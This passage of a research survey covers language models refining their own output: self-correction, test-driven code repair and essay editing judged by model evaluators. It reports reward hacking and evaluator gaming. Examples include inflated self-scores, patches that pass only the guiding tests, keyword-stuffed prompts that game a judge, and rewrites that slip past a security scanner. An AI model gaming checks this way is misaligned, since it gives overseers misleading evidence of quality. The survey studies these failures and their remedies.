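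Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025), in *Illusions of reflection*, studied a case between these two. Eight models had to write trick questions with a tempting wrong answer, without copying published tests. Three model evaluators flagged invalid questions, and the original model had to explain each failure before trying again. The average share of valid questions rose from 23.0% to 44.1%. But of the 120 initial failures that the researchers classified, 97 led to a repeat of the same kind of fault, even though the model had been told which questions failed and had written an explanation.

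### Models that check their work before answering

An outside pass may add little to a reasoning model because it repeats checks the model already made in its chain of thought. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured how useful those checks were in eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems. They found every possible final answer in a model's reasoning and compared each answer with the next.

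More than 90% of the steps from one answer to the next left the answer unchanged, and usually less than 2% changed a wrong answer to a right one. The text after the first possible answer used between 16.8% and 47.8% of the tokens, depending on the model, but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 points. Models also rechecked more on easy problems than on hard ones.

Some internal checking may still be useful despite these figures, because Kang and colleagues counted only what happened after a model had reached an answer. A correction made halfway through the first solution counts as part of that solution. In their training experiment, two models scored 4.05 points higher on average when trained on solutions with six possible answers each than when trained on solutions cut off at the first answer, but 3.75 of those points came from better first answers.

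Built-in reasoning makes another unaided pass over the same answer less valuable, but reasoning models can still gain from further passes. On *RefineBench*, the instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-30B lost 1.6 points over four unaided passes, while its reasoning version gained 1.4. Allowing Gemini 2.5 Pro to think for longer raised its scores but hardly changed how they moved from pass to pass. Reasoning models also improved greatly when the prompt listed the items they had failed, because they could not have worked out the graders' checklist by thinking longer beforehand.

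Training can make that reading more useful. *ThinkTwice* trained the small reasoning model Qwen3-4B both to solve problems and to refine its solutions. Before refinement, it scored 5 points higher on AIME problems, with four attempts each, than a model trained by a standard method. After one refinement pass, the gap was 11.5 points.

### Results from 2026

Few recent studies test refinement without outside help. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, finds that almost every new system relies on an external signal such as program execution or retrieved documents. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) is one exception. It tested up to three rounds of correction on two Qwen3 models across six benchmarks, and the first round brought most of the improvement. Later rounds added nothing when the program accepted only rewrites that raised an internal score. When it accepted every rewrite,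 the 4-billion-parameter model kept improving, while the 8-billion-parameter model peaked in round two. The method defaults to one round.

Newer models can find many inserted faults themselves. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) inserted small faults into 2,000 answers, such as a reversed condition or a missing step. Asked only to improve the answers, Gemini 3 Flash repaired 86.3% of the faults, and simulated user feedback raised that to 95.6%. For the much smaller Qwen3-8B, the figures were 42.7% and 77.9%. An inserted fault often clashes with the text around it, which probably makes it easier to spot than a model's own mistake. Gemini also resolved 70% of complaints from real conversations when it had no feedback and 89% when it did, but the automatic judgments behind those two figures agreed poorly with human ones.

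Models still struggle to use feedback in some settings. *CCTU* (2026) tests whether models can call software tools while obeying constraints, and gives them detailed feedback when they break one. Claude Opus 4.6 corrected 65.36% of its violations. Every other model corrected fewer than 60%, including the older o3, which corrected 18.57%. Extended thinking raised the correction rate for some models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, but lowered it for others. The proposed explanation for the decline is that long reasoning can commit a model more firmly to a mistaken approach.

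A model is worse at recognizing a good repair when it would need feedback to make that repair itself. Don-Yehiya and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Flash pairs of revisions by Qwen3-8B in which only one had fixed the planted fault. Gemini chose the fixed version 87.7% of the time when it had been able to repair that fault without feedback, but 72.2% when it had needed feedback. A loop that uses one model as both optimizer and evaluator is therefore more likely to reject a good repair on the problems where the model needs feedback.

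## Code repair with compilers and tests

In a repair loop, a compiler or test suite serves as the evaluator. A program runs the model's code and returns any error message to the model, which then tries again.

### The loop, step by step

In *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, Johin Arimbur uses a simple version:

1. The model receives a function's name, inputs and description, and writes the code.
2. A script removes any explanation around the code, adds the problem's tests and runs everything, allowing 15 seconds per test.
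3. If every test passes, the loop ends. Otherwise, the script records the error message.
4. The model receives the problem, its latest code and the error message, and writes a corrected version, which goes back to step 2.

Each repair is one pass. Running the tests takes almost no compute and replaces the model call for evaluation, so a pass takes one model call instead of two, and a loop of k passes makes at most 1 + k calls. As with an oracle label, the loop stops as soon as a program passes the tests, so the share of problems with a program that passes those tests can't fall. But tests can be written before anyone knows the right program, so a deployed system can use them too.

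### Up to ten repairs with existing tools

Many research tools stop after three repairs. In *Is Three the Magic Number?*, Kiecker, Reichmann and colleagues tested whether that is enough. They ran four published tools and a plain chat-style baseline for up to ten repairs, using three inexpensive models (Gemma-4 31B, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-4o-mini) at a temperature of 0.2.

INTERVENOR writes short Python functions for HumanEval, and OpenCodeInterpreter writes them for MBPP, a set of basic programming problems. LDB translates code between programming languages. CASCADE and the baseline write tests for existing code. The table shows the percent increase in the share of completed tasks from each step to the next repair, averaged over the three models.

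| Repair | Baseline | INTERVENOR | CASCADE | OpenCodeInterpreter, tests in first prompt | OpenCodeInterpreter, no tests in first prompt | LDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 266.7 | 6.7 | 14.3 | 4.6 | 871.4 | 31.7 |
| 2 | 92.2 | 1.7 | 3.1 | 0.7 | 11.0 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 1.2 | 3.0 | 0.3 | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 12.7 | 1.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 5.9 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 6 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
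| 7 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| 8 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 9 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 10 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

These are relative gains, so a rise from 50% to 55% of tasks counts as 10%. Kiecker and colleagues conclude that the first three to four repairs bring most of the achievable gain, and that repairs after the fifth to seventh add little.

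The first three repairs brought more than 90% of the ten-repair gain for CASCADE, LDB and both versions of OpenCodeInterpreter, according to a rough estimate that compounds the gains from each repair. The share was about 77% for the baseline and 67% for INTERVENOR, rising to 88% and 81% after a fourth repair. INTERVENOR's late gains of 0.7% equal about one HumanEval problem per model. Kiecker and colleagues did not repeat every run, so gains that small could be due to chance.

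### Why the tool shaped the curve more than the model

For any one tool, the three models' curves had similar shapes even when they started far apart. On LDB's translation task, Qwen started near 30% and Gemma near 85%, yet both levelled off at about the same point. A tool's designers determine how much is left to repair when they choose what the first prompt contains, what feedback the model gets after a failure and which check ends the loop.

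OpenCodeInterpreter's first repair raised completion by 4.6% in the original version, which includes the tests in its first prompt, and by 871.4% in a version where the model received no test information until its first program had failed. After that repair, the two versions behaved similarly.

A completion rate can grow almost tenfold only if it starts at about 10% or lower, so at least one model must have failed roughly nine in ten of these basic problems at first. This is probably because it gave its functions the wrong names. MBPP describes each task in a sentence or two, and its tests call the solution by a specific name, so a correct program with a different name fails every test. The first error message contains the name the tests expect.

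Most of that enormous gain was therefore information that the first prompt could have contained, as in Huang and colleagues' rerun of Self-Refine.

The evidence on tools and models comes from comparing plotted curves. All three models are also cheap, and Kiecker and colleagues note that stronger models may need fewer repairs.

### Seven models, four repairs

Arimbur kept the tool fixed and tested seven models from 2024 and 2025 on 164 HumanEval problems and 257 MBPP problems, with up to four repairs at a temperature of 0. The tables show the percentage of problems solved by each pass.

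**HumanEval**

| Model | Total gain | Pass 0 | Pass 1 | Pass 2 | Pass 3 | Pass 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.8 | 67.1 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 76.2 | 76.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.4 | 82.9 | 89.6 | 90.9 | 92.7 | 93.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 14.0 | 75.6 | 84.8 | 87.2 | 89.0 | 89.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 6.7 | 87.2 | 91.5 | 92.7 | 93.9 | 93.9 |
| Qwen3 32B | 4.9 | 87.8 | 90.2 | 92.1 | 92.7 | 92.7 |
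| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.8 | 86.6 | 95.7 | 95.7 | 96.3 | 96.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17.1 | 73.2 | 82.9 | 86.6 | 89.6 | 90.2 |

**MBPP**

| Model | Total gain | Pass 0 | Pass 1 | Pass 2 | Pass 3 | Pass 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.0 | 55.6 | 66.9 | 69.6 | 70.8 | 71.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 23.0 | 67.7 | 86.4 | 89.5 | 89.9 | 90.7 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 17.9 | 65.4 | 77.4 | 80.5 | 82.9 | 83.3 |
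| Llama 4 Maverick | 20.6 | 72.0 | 85.6 | 88.7 | 91.8 | 92.6 |
| Qwen3 32B | 17.5 | 70.8 | 81.7 | 85.6 | 87.9 | 88.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.0 | 63.8 | 86.8 | 91.8 | 93.4 | 93.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.7 | 66.5 | 85.2 | 89.1 | 92.2 | 92.2 |

Every model improved on both benchmarks, and the first two repairs brought between 76% and 95% of the total gain.

The share of remaining failures that each repair fixes is a better measure of its effect. Llama 3.3 70B's HumanEval scores correspond to 136, 147, 149, 152 and 153 solved problems. The first repair fixed 11 of 28 failures (39%), the second 2 of 17 (12%), the third 3 of 15 (20%) and the fourth 1 of 12 (8%). If the rate had stayed at 39%, as the constant-rate formula assumes, four repairs would have left about 4 failures instead of 11. The differences among the later rates mean little, because one more problem solved in the second repair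 would have raised its rate from 12% to 18%.

The gains on MBPP may be larger partly because Arimbur's first prompt contained no tests. When a Python test fails, the error message normally shows the failing line, which can include the expected answer. HumanEval's descriptions often contain worked examples, so a failed test there gives the model less new information.

A large gain can also reflect an avoidably low first score. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained the most on HumanEval, but it started low partly because its reasoning text sometimes got mixed into the extracted code. Qwen3 32B had the same problem when Arimbur turned on its reasoning mode. Its score then rose 14.0 points, from 75.0% to 89.0%. With the mode off, it gained only 4.9 points but finished higher, going from 87.8% to 92.7%.

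### Which errors the models repaired

Repair rates on HumanEval depended strongly on the type of error:

| Error | What went wrong | Repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Name error | The code uses a variable or function that does not exist | about 77% |
| Syntax error | The code is not valid Python | about 66% |
| Assertion error | The code runs but gives a wrong answer | about 45% |

A name error identifies the missing name, which often makes the fix obvious. An assertion error shows that the result is wrong but not which step of the logic caused it. On MBPP, where programs are shorter, the models repaired about 63% of assertion errors.

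Assertion errors were also the most common failure in every model's first drafts, so they largely determine where the curve levels off. Early passes fix the easier errors, leaving mostly faulty logic for later passes.

Repeated repairs sometimes worked. Llama 3.1 8B gave wrong answers to one HumanEval problem three times before solving it on the third repair. On another problem, all five of its attempts failed with assertion errors. Maverick's successive attempts produced a wrong answer, a name error, two more wrong answers, and a program that ran out of time. A few problems were not solved by any model.

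### Asking the model to reason before repairing

The main experiment gave the model the error message and asked for a corrected function. Arimbur compared this prompt with two others on HumanEval. One asked for a short explanation of the bug before the fix. The other asked the model to work through what the error showed, what caused it and how to fix it. The table gives the gain in percentage points after two repairs. One run is missing because API limits interrupted it.

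| Model | Error only | Explain first | Reason step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.8 | 10.4 | 11.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.7 | 11.0 | 12.2 |
| Llama 4 Scout | not available | 9.1 | 10.4 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3.7 | 6.1 | 7.3 |

Step-by-step reasoning did best with every model, but the size of its advantage is uncertain. Llama 3.3 70B's first drafts scored between 81.1% and 84.1% across the three runs, although the first prompt was the same and the temperature was 0. With the error-only prompt, this model gained 6.7 points after two repairs in one run and 7.9 in the main experiment. Using the main experiment's figure reduces the advantage of step-by-step reasoning from 5.5 points to about 4.

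### A harder benchmark

Arimbur also gave four of the models 50 competitive programming problems from LiveCodeBench. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 10% to 12%, Qwen3 32B from 8% to 10%, Scout from 6% to 14% and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 0% to 16%. The Llama and Qwen3 gains are one problem each.

Flash solved none of the 50 LiveCodeBench problems at the first attempt, which is suspicious because 18 of them were easy and it had solved 86.6% of HumanEval at the first attempt. Arimbur attributes this partly to LiveCodeBench's requirement that programs read input and print output in a set format. Some of Flash's eight repairs may therefore have corrected the format more than the algorithm. Even after four repair attempts per problem, no model solved more than 16% of the problems.

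### Repair or five fresh attempts

Arimbur compared the loop with independent sampling on HumanEval. Each model wrote five fresh programs per problem at a temperature of 0.8, and a problem counted as solved if any of the five passed the tests.

| Model | Solved by repair | Tokens | Solved by five samples | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.8% | 195,000 | 79.9% | 219,000 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.3% | 112,000 | 90.9% | 231,000 |
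| Llama 4 Scout | 89.6% | 155,000 | 86.0% | 255,000 |
| Qwen3 32B | 92.7% | 102,000 | 92.7% | 223,000 |

Arimbur concludes that repair always uses fewer tokens than sampling and that it suits stronger models better. But the token comparison is unfair to sampling, because the repair loop stopped as soon as a program passed, while the sampler wrote all five programs even when the first one was right.

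A sampler can also run the tests after each program and stop at the first success. Llama 3.3 70B's 820 samples used about 280 tokens each. If its first samples failed as often as its first drafts did in the repair loop, 28 problems would need more than one attempt. The sampler would write at most 164 + 4 × 28 = 276 programs and use about 78,000 tokens, compared with 112,000 for the repair loop. The actual total would be somewhat higher because hard problems need longer programs. Sampling would also use fewer tokens than repair for the other three models, by the same estimate.

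The accuracy results are more favourable to repair, though the margins are small. Llama 3.3 70B solved four more problems with repair than with sampling, while Llama 3.1 8B solved about five more with sampling. The two methods also ran at different temperatures, so the comparison does not isolate the value of the error messages.

### When the same tests give feedback and the score

In Arimbur's experiments, the tests that produce the error messages also decide the score. A program that handles only the tested cases therefore counts as a success. To measure how often this happens, researchers need a second set of tests that the loop never uses.

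Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*, studied a repair loop on 449 real bug reports and feature requests from Python projects. A model wrote a test for each issue, and the loop revised the code, or occasionally the test, until the test passed or the loop reached 15 iterations. An issue counted as solved if the final code passed the project's own hidden tests.

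With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 220 of the first patches (proposed code changes) failed the generated test. The loop got 22 of them to pass, but 14 of those 22 failed the hidden tests. The other eight passed the hidden tests, though one of them had been correct before the loop changed it. The loop also broke two patches that had been correct. The net gain was therefore five solved issues, even though 22 more patches passed the generated test.

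In one case, the web framework Django displayed stored JSON data in Python's format instead of JSON's. The generated test checked a single valid example. The revised patch passed that test but returned a blank placeholder for data that could not be converted to JSON. The hidden tests required Django to show such data unchanged.

The problem remained when the model saw only a pass or fail result and not the generated test. Of the 14 patches that then passed the generated test, eight failed the hidden tests. According to the review *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), these results apply to this particular loop and do not show that all test-guided repair lowers quality.

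### Whole repositories and newer agents

Newer coding agents work on whole repositories, searching files, editing code and running commands over many steps. In *ExecCritic*, Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested how much such agents gain from up to five revisions. They used SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, two collections of issues from real software projects. One agent wrote a test for each issue, and a second agent revised the code using the test's output but could neither read nor change the test. Hidden official tests determined the score, and each result is the mean of three runs.

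| Repairing model and benchmark | No feedback | Qwen's tests | GPT-5.6's tests | Official failing tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6, SWE-bench Verified | 81.5% | not run | 85.7% | 89.7% |
| GPT-5.6, SWE-bench Pro | 61.6% | not run | 62.3% | 73.4% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, SWE-bench Verified | 61.2% | 57.3% | 65.3% | 69.4% |

Feedback from its own tests made Qwen worse at repairing code. Only 22.2% of those tests failed on the faulty code and passed on the official fix, compared with 87.8% of GPT-5.6's tests. A test that fails on the official fix can lead the agent away from a correct patch. A repair loop's score can therefore fall when the tests that guide it differ from the tests that grade it.

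A good test can expose a specific fault. In another Django issue, the code had to raise an error if a certain argument was not a set. The first patch checked the type only when the argument was not empty, so it accepted an empty list. The generated test used an empty list, and one revision fixed the condition.

The gain on SWE-bench Pro may be small because each generated test targets a single behaviour. A fix there must make a median of three failing official tests pass, compared with one on SWE-bench Verified. The official tests raised GPT-5.6's score by 11.8 points, so the model could use good feedback.

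Tao and colleagues trained separate Qwen agents for testing and repair. With these agents, revision raised the score from 68.3% to 72.6%. The 120 runs that entered revision took an average of 13 extra steps out of a possible 200.

In *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026) report pass-by-pass figures for an agent they gave a first attempt and up to three further passes on 55 repository issues. The first two rows below show the average rise in the share of tests passed, in percentage points. The last two show how often a pass improved the result when improvement was still possible.

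| Measure | Pass 1 | Pass 2 | Pass 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet, average rise | 15.6 | 6.8 | 2.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, average rise | 9.7 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| Claude Sonnet, passes that helped | 42% | 36% | 22% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, passes that helped | 16% | 7% | 9% |

The average rise shrinks partly because issues that are already solved add nothing to it. The last two rows exclude those issues, and Sonnet's success rate still falls, possibly because the remaining issues are harder. At most 2.9% of passes made the result worse.

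The choice of model explained about half the variation in results. Telling the agent which tests still failed made no detectable difference compared with showing it only its last patch or nothing. This may not contradict Kiecker and colleagues, who compared the shapes of curves, while Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues compared final scores. The second experiment was also too small to rule out a useful effect of feedback.

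While preparing the study, they ran their scoring program on 50 patches known to be correct, and 23 failed because of faults in the program. A loop with that evaluator would have sent correct code back for repair, so any new test set-up is worth running on a known solution first.

Larger tasks can benefit from more passes. In *Asuka-Bench*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) had agents build 50 complete websites from deliberately vague requests. A GPT-5.4 agent tested each site in a browser, and a second model call turned the failures into written feedback. With GPT-5.4 as the builder, the weighted share of requirements met rose from 56.6% to 82.1% after one pass and 90.1% after two. Claude Sonnet 4.6 started at 55.7%, reached 89.4% after two passes and met every requirement after seven.

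Information missing from the vague request explains only part of the gain from feedback. Given the full specification at the start, Claude Sonnet 4.6 met 68.1% of the requirements in a single attempt, 12.4 points more than in its first attempt from the vague request. That difference is a little over a third of the 33.7 points it gained in two passes from the vague request. Because the same browser tests supplied both the feedback and the score, the perfect final result may not extend to behaviour they did not check.

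Many agents also write and run tests without a separate loop that prompts them to. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) examined six models on the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified. When agents wrote test files, they ran them an average of 4.8 times on issues they solved and 6.5 times on issues they did not. Harder issues probably led to more attempts, so a high number of test runs does not indicate success.

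GPT-5.2 created test files for 2.4% of the issues and solved 71.8%, while Claude Opus 4.5 created them for 83.6% and solved 74.4%. Chen and colleagues then changed the prompts of four models to encourage or discourage new test files. The number of solved issues changed by at most 13 out of 500, and no difference was statistically significant.

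## Essay editing: when the evaluator's score rises and quality does not

A loop that edits essays usually relies on a model's score, which can rise because the essay has improved or because the edits have moved it towards whatever the evaluator overrates. The second case is evaluator gaming, which researchers also call in-context reward hacking. In code repair, hidden tests can expose a patch that satisfies only the tests that guided it, but essays have no such tests.

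In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) provided the first clear measurement of an evaluator's score rising when essay quality does not. People and the evaluator marked the same essays with the same rubric, so different criteria could not explain a gap between their scores.

### Twenty-three essays, five passes

The experiment began with 23 personal essays from college applications. In each run, one model, either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, was both evaluator and optimizer, under separate prompts and with no outside check. As evaluator, it wrote comments and gave marks from 1 to 10 for conventions (grammar and punctuation), depth, details and style, plus an overall mark. As optimizer, it rewrote the essay using those comments and marks. Each run lasted five passes.

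The researchers recruited 23 annotators, all native English speakers with a humanities degree or a job teaching the humanities. Three of them scored each essay without seeing the conversation that produced it, and no annotator scored two drafts from the same run. An offline evaluator, the same model reading one essay at a time, also scored the drafts, but its scores did not affect the rewriting.

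GPT-3.5 and the annotators gave the original essays similar marks. Over the five passes, GPT-3.5's marks rose and then stayed high, while the annotators' marks stalled and fell at the end. The offline evaluator's marks stayed close to the annotators'. GPT-4 also overrated its rewrites, but by less, and the annotators' marks for them rose in the later passes.

In the GPT-3.5 runs, conventions were the only item on which both the evaluator's marks and the human marks kept improving. Human marks for depth, details and style either levelled off after one pass or declined in the last few. A developer who trusted the evaluator would have kept running passes that mostly corrected grammar.

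### One essay under revision

In the essay from a sample GPT-3.5 run, the applicant describes failing to lead a school choral speaking team, then winning the members' trust over lunch. The table gives the evaluator's marks and their sum. This run also included a mark for originality.

| Draft | Style | Depth | Details | Originality | Conventions | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 29 |
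| After pass 1 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 | 9 | 38 |
| After pass 2 | 8 | 9 | 9 | 8 | 9 | 43 |
| After pass 3 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 40 |

The evaluator's first feedback listed a lack of vivid sensory descriptions as a weakness. After one pass, its feedback listed vivid sensory descriptions as a strength, and its score for details rose from 5 to 8. But the rewrite had added almost no detail. It kept the original's wind, rain and mud, and replaced "I felt a shadow enveloping me" with a plain statement of disappointment.

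The evaluator's next feedback was to deepen the reflection. The optimizer reworded the opening paragraph and added two sentences about trust, motivation and collaboration at the end, and the score for depth rose from 7 to 9. The original had ended with a quip about reaching the top three, which the added sentences spoil. A human reader might well think the essay got worse.

Pass 3 left the essay unchanged, yet the evaluator's mark for details fell from 9 to 7, and its feedback was to add more. The total score can change by three points even when the text does not, so a small rise from one pass to the next is weak evidence that the essay improved.

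### Where the gap comes from

Each role could read either the last round of the exchange or the last three, which gave four settings. These are the results for GPT-3.5:

| Evaluator reads | Optimizer reads | Gap between evaluator and human marks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 round | 1 round | Clear |
| 3 rounds | 3 rounds | Larger |
| 1 round | 3 rounds | Not statistically significant |
| 3 rounds | 1 round | Not statistically significant |

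The amount of history alone can't explain this pattern. In the two unequal settings, one role had more history than either role had in the one-round setting, but the gap was clear only when both roles had the same history. Each setting had only 23 essays, so a modest gap in the unequal settings could have gone undetected.

Pan and colleagues suggest that the writer and evaluator share a blind spot because they are the same model. Suppose the evaluator's score is the essay's real quality plus an error. A solemn closing moral might lower the quality by one point and raise the error by two, so the score rises by one. Another writer might respond to a request for "more depth" with a new memory, but the same model tends to add the kind of sentence it overrates as an evaluator. The next round of comments is then based on a draft that includes that sentence.

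This happens without any change to the model's parameters, because the text that each call passes to the next steers the output toward a higher score. Training against a flawed evaluator can produce a far wider gap between score and quality. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) rewarded a 4-billion-parameter model for arithmetic answers that its own judge accepted. The judge's pass rate rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%.

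The blind-spot explanation doesn't easily account for the offline evaluator's results. The offline evaluator was the same model with the same rubric, so it should have overrated the same sentences, but its marks stayed near the human ones. The conversation probably also inflated the marks inside the loop. An evaluator with its earlier advice in context may give a higher mark for following that advice, even if the essay didn't improve. The experiment doesn't separate this effect from blind spots.

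### Self-bias over ten passes

Scores can also inflate without a long shared history. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, ran self-refinement for ten passes with each call reading only the most recent draft or feedback. Their main task was translation into English from Yoruba, Javanese, Armenian and Igbo, with scores from 0 for a perfect translation down to −25. They measured self-bias as the average difference between a model's score for its own output and the true score:

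bias = (1/n) Σ (model's score − true score)

For most translations, an automatic comparison with a reference text served as a proxy for the true score. Self-bias grew with repeated refinement in all six models. A graduate student also scored a sample of 50 Yoruba examples by hand. Measured against those scores, GPT-4's bias rose from 8.1 points on the first draft to 14.6 after ten passes, Gemini's from 9.6 to 17.6, and GPT-3.5's from 19.6 to 21.9. The translations had not measurably improved, although their fluency and understandability rose on an automatic metric.

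One Yoruba sentence is about mice that are no longer diabetic. GPT-4's first draft reversed the meaning, with "four rats without diabetes that have developed diabetes", and both GPT-4 and the human rater gave it −11. Two passes later, the draft read "four non-diabetic rats that have developed diabetes". The human rater still gave it −11, but GPT-4 gave it 0, a perfect score.

The loop accepted a rewrite only if the model's own score improved, so it kept the best version according to a faulty score. Selecting this way inflates scores even when nothing is rewritten. Xu and colleagues had Mixtral score independent translations and choose the one it rated highest. Its bias was 12.4 points with a single translation and 18.5 points when it chose from 32.

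The bias of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 levelled off after the fifth pass, while the bias of the two smaller versions kept growing.

Self-bias doesn't affect every editing decision. Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, offered four mid-tier models edits that a program had confirmed as valid, such as adding a required word. Models rejected 15.3% of the valid edits to their own drafts, while other models rejected 20.4% of the same edits, a difference that could be due to chance. Scoring style depends on taste, which has little bearing on whether a text contains a required word.

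### Evaluators of 2025 and 2026

Longer reasoning has not removed the bias. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) reports that two reasoning models, QwQ-32B and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, still favoured their own answers more than the reference judgments did.

Some developers still report the evaluator's score as evidence of progress. In *Improving Collaborative Storytelling with a Multi-Agent Framework Based on Large Language Models* (2026), the evaluator reads the previous story and its own previous feedback, then judges whether the new story is better. Scores rose over successive passes with every model, and some stories reached 100% after two or three passes. The developers checked various examples by hand and concluded that their rubric had limited self-preference. But their evaluator reads the same kind of history that inflated GPT-3.5's scores, so the rising scores are weak evidence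 of better stories.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a blunter case, in which an optimizer was rewriting another model's prompt and the evaluator gave heavy weight to certain keywords. The optimizer changed the prompt so that every explanation began with boilerplate full of those keywords, which raised the score but added no meaning.

These studies show that newer evaluators can still be gamed, but none of them repeats the essay experiment with human marks on every draft, so the size of the gap for a current model is unknown.

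### Harm to qualities that nobody scores

Even when an evaluator scores one quality accurately, rewriting to raise that score can also damage another. Alexander Pan, Jones and colleagues (2024) report in *Feedback Loops with Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* that when a model repeatedly revised tweets to attract more engagement from simulated readers, the tweets became more toxic.

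Code can become less secure in the same way. *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation* (Shukla, Joshi and Syed, 2025) had GPT-4o rewrite ten secure C and Java programs ten times each under four kinds of prompt, with no evaluator in the loop. The average number of security flaws per program rose from 2.1 in the first iterations to 6.2 in the last three.

Requests for new features led to 158 distinct flaws, requests for speed to 124, and even requests for better security to 38. In one series of rewrites for efficiency, the first rewrite removed the checks that keep a program within its allotted memory. The code may well have run faster, and an evaluator that measured only speed would then have approved it.

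Adding a security scanner to the loop does not fully solve the problem. In *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*, Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-Nano refine programs for ten rounds and rejected any rewrite in which the scanner found new flaws. By the scanner's count, no program ended with a higher number of serious flaws than it started with. But Claude Opus 4.5, which reviewed the code from outside the loop, found more hidden security flaws than at the start in 20.8% of the runs, compared with 12.5% without the scanner.

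The difference is at most eight runs out of 96, which is weak evidence that scanning makes code worse but better evidence that a scan can miss damage. In one example, the model was asked to simplify the code and deleted a function that validated user input. The remaining code matched none of the scanner's patterns for flaws.

Repeated rewriting can make prose more certain than the original. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had models paraphrase sentences from radiology reports several times, again without an evaluator. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of the sentences more certain after one paraphrase and 40% after five. A possible diagnosis can thus become a definite one, and an evaluator that scores clarity might prefer the new sentence.

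Personal essays also lose their author's voice. In *Voice Under Revision*, van Nuenen (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each revise 300 personal stories once. All three used fewer first-person pronouns and common function words, longer words, and a more varied vocabulary. An instruction to preserve the author's voice made the changes 32% smaller but did not reverse them.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

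Giving the evaluator a fresh context has the most support. In the GPT-3.5 loop, the clear gap between score and quality disappeared when the evaluator and the writer had unequal histories. The offline evaluator's scores also agreed with the annotators', although they were never used to guide a rewrite.

Seeing an earlier score can also lower an evaluator's marks. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models mark 20 fixed texts out of 5, with a pass mark of 4. In one condition, the prompt described the text as a revision and included a random earlier score below the pass mark. Seven of the eight models then gave lower marks. Claude Sonnet 4.5's marks fell by 0.71 points on average, and its acceptance rate fell by 22 percentage points. In a loop, such a drop would trigger refinement passes that the text did not need.

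Warning GPT-4.1 to ignore an earlier score did not reduce that score's effect when it marked a summary, but such a warning did help in a separate labelling task. Leaving earlier scores out of the prompt is simpler and more dependable.

A fresh context may not make the evaluator much better at finding faults. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and writing and had Claude Opus 4.6 look for them.

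| Review | Planted errors found | Reported errors that matched a planted one |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh session | 27.1% | 31.5% |
| Original session, one review | 28.3% | 26.2% |
| Original session, second review | 22.7% | 21.0% |

On a measure that combines both columns, the fresh session clearly beat a second review in the original session, but its lead over a single review in the original session could be due to chance. Song also excluded one run because its records could not be verified. Xu and colleagues' translation loop shows that a model with little history can still score its own work too highly.

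**A different model as evaluator.** Pan and colleagues always used the same model for both roles. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested other reviewers on the same planted errors, though not in a rewriting loop. A single GPT-5.4 review was not significantly better than a fresh Opus session, but the two found partly different errors. One review by each found 56.7% of the errors, against 42.7% for two Opus reviews. Two GPT-5.4 reviews were not significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the gain may come from using a stronger reviewer rather than a different one. The lighter Gemini 2.5 Flash was no better than Opus reviewing its own work.

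Models from different companies may also favor the same style. The three models that revised personal stories all changed them in the same direction, so an evaluator from another company could approve the same loss of voice.

Researchers have tested **a second evaluator outside the loop** to detect problems, but not to stop a run. The offline evaluator detected that GPT-3.5's marks were inflated, and Claude Opus 4.5 found flaws that the scanner had missed. The second evaluator's comments and marks have to stay hidden from the optimizer, or the rewriting could start to exploit that evaluator's errors too.

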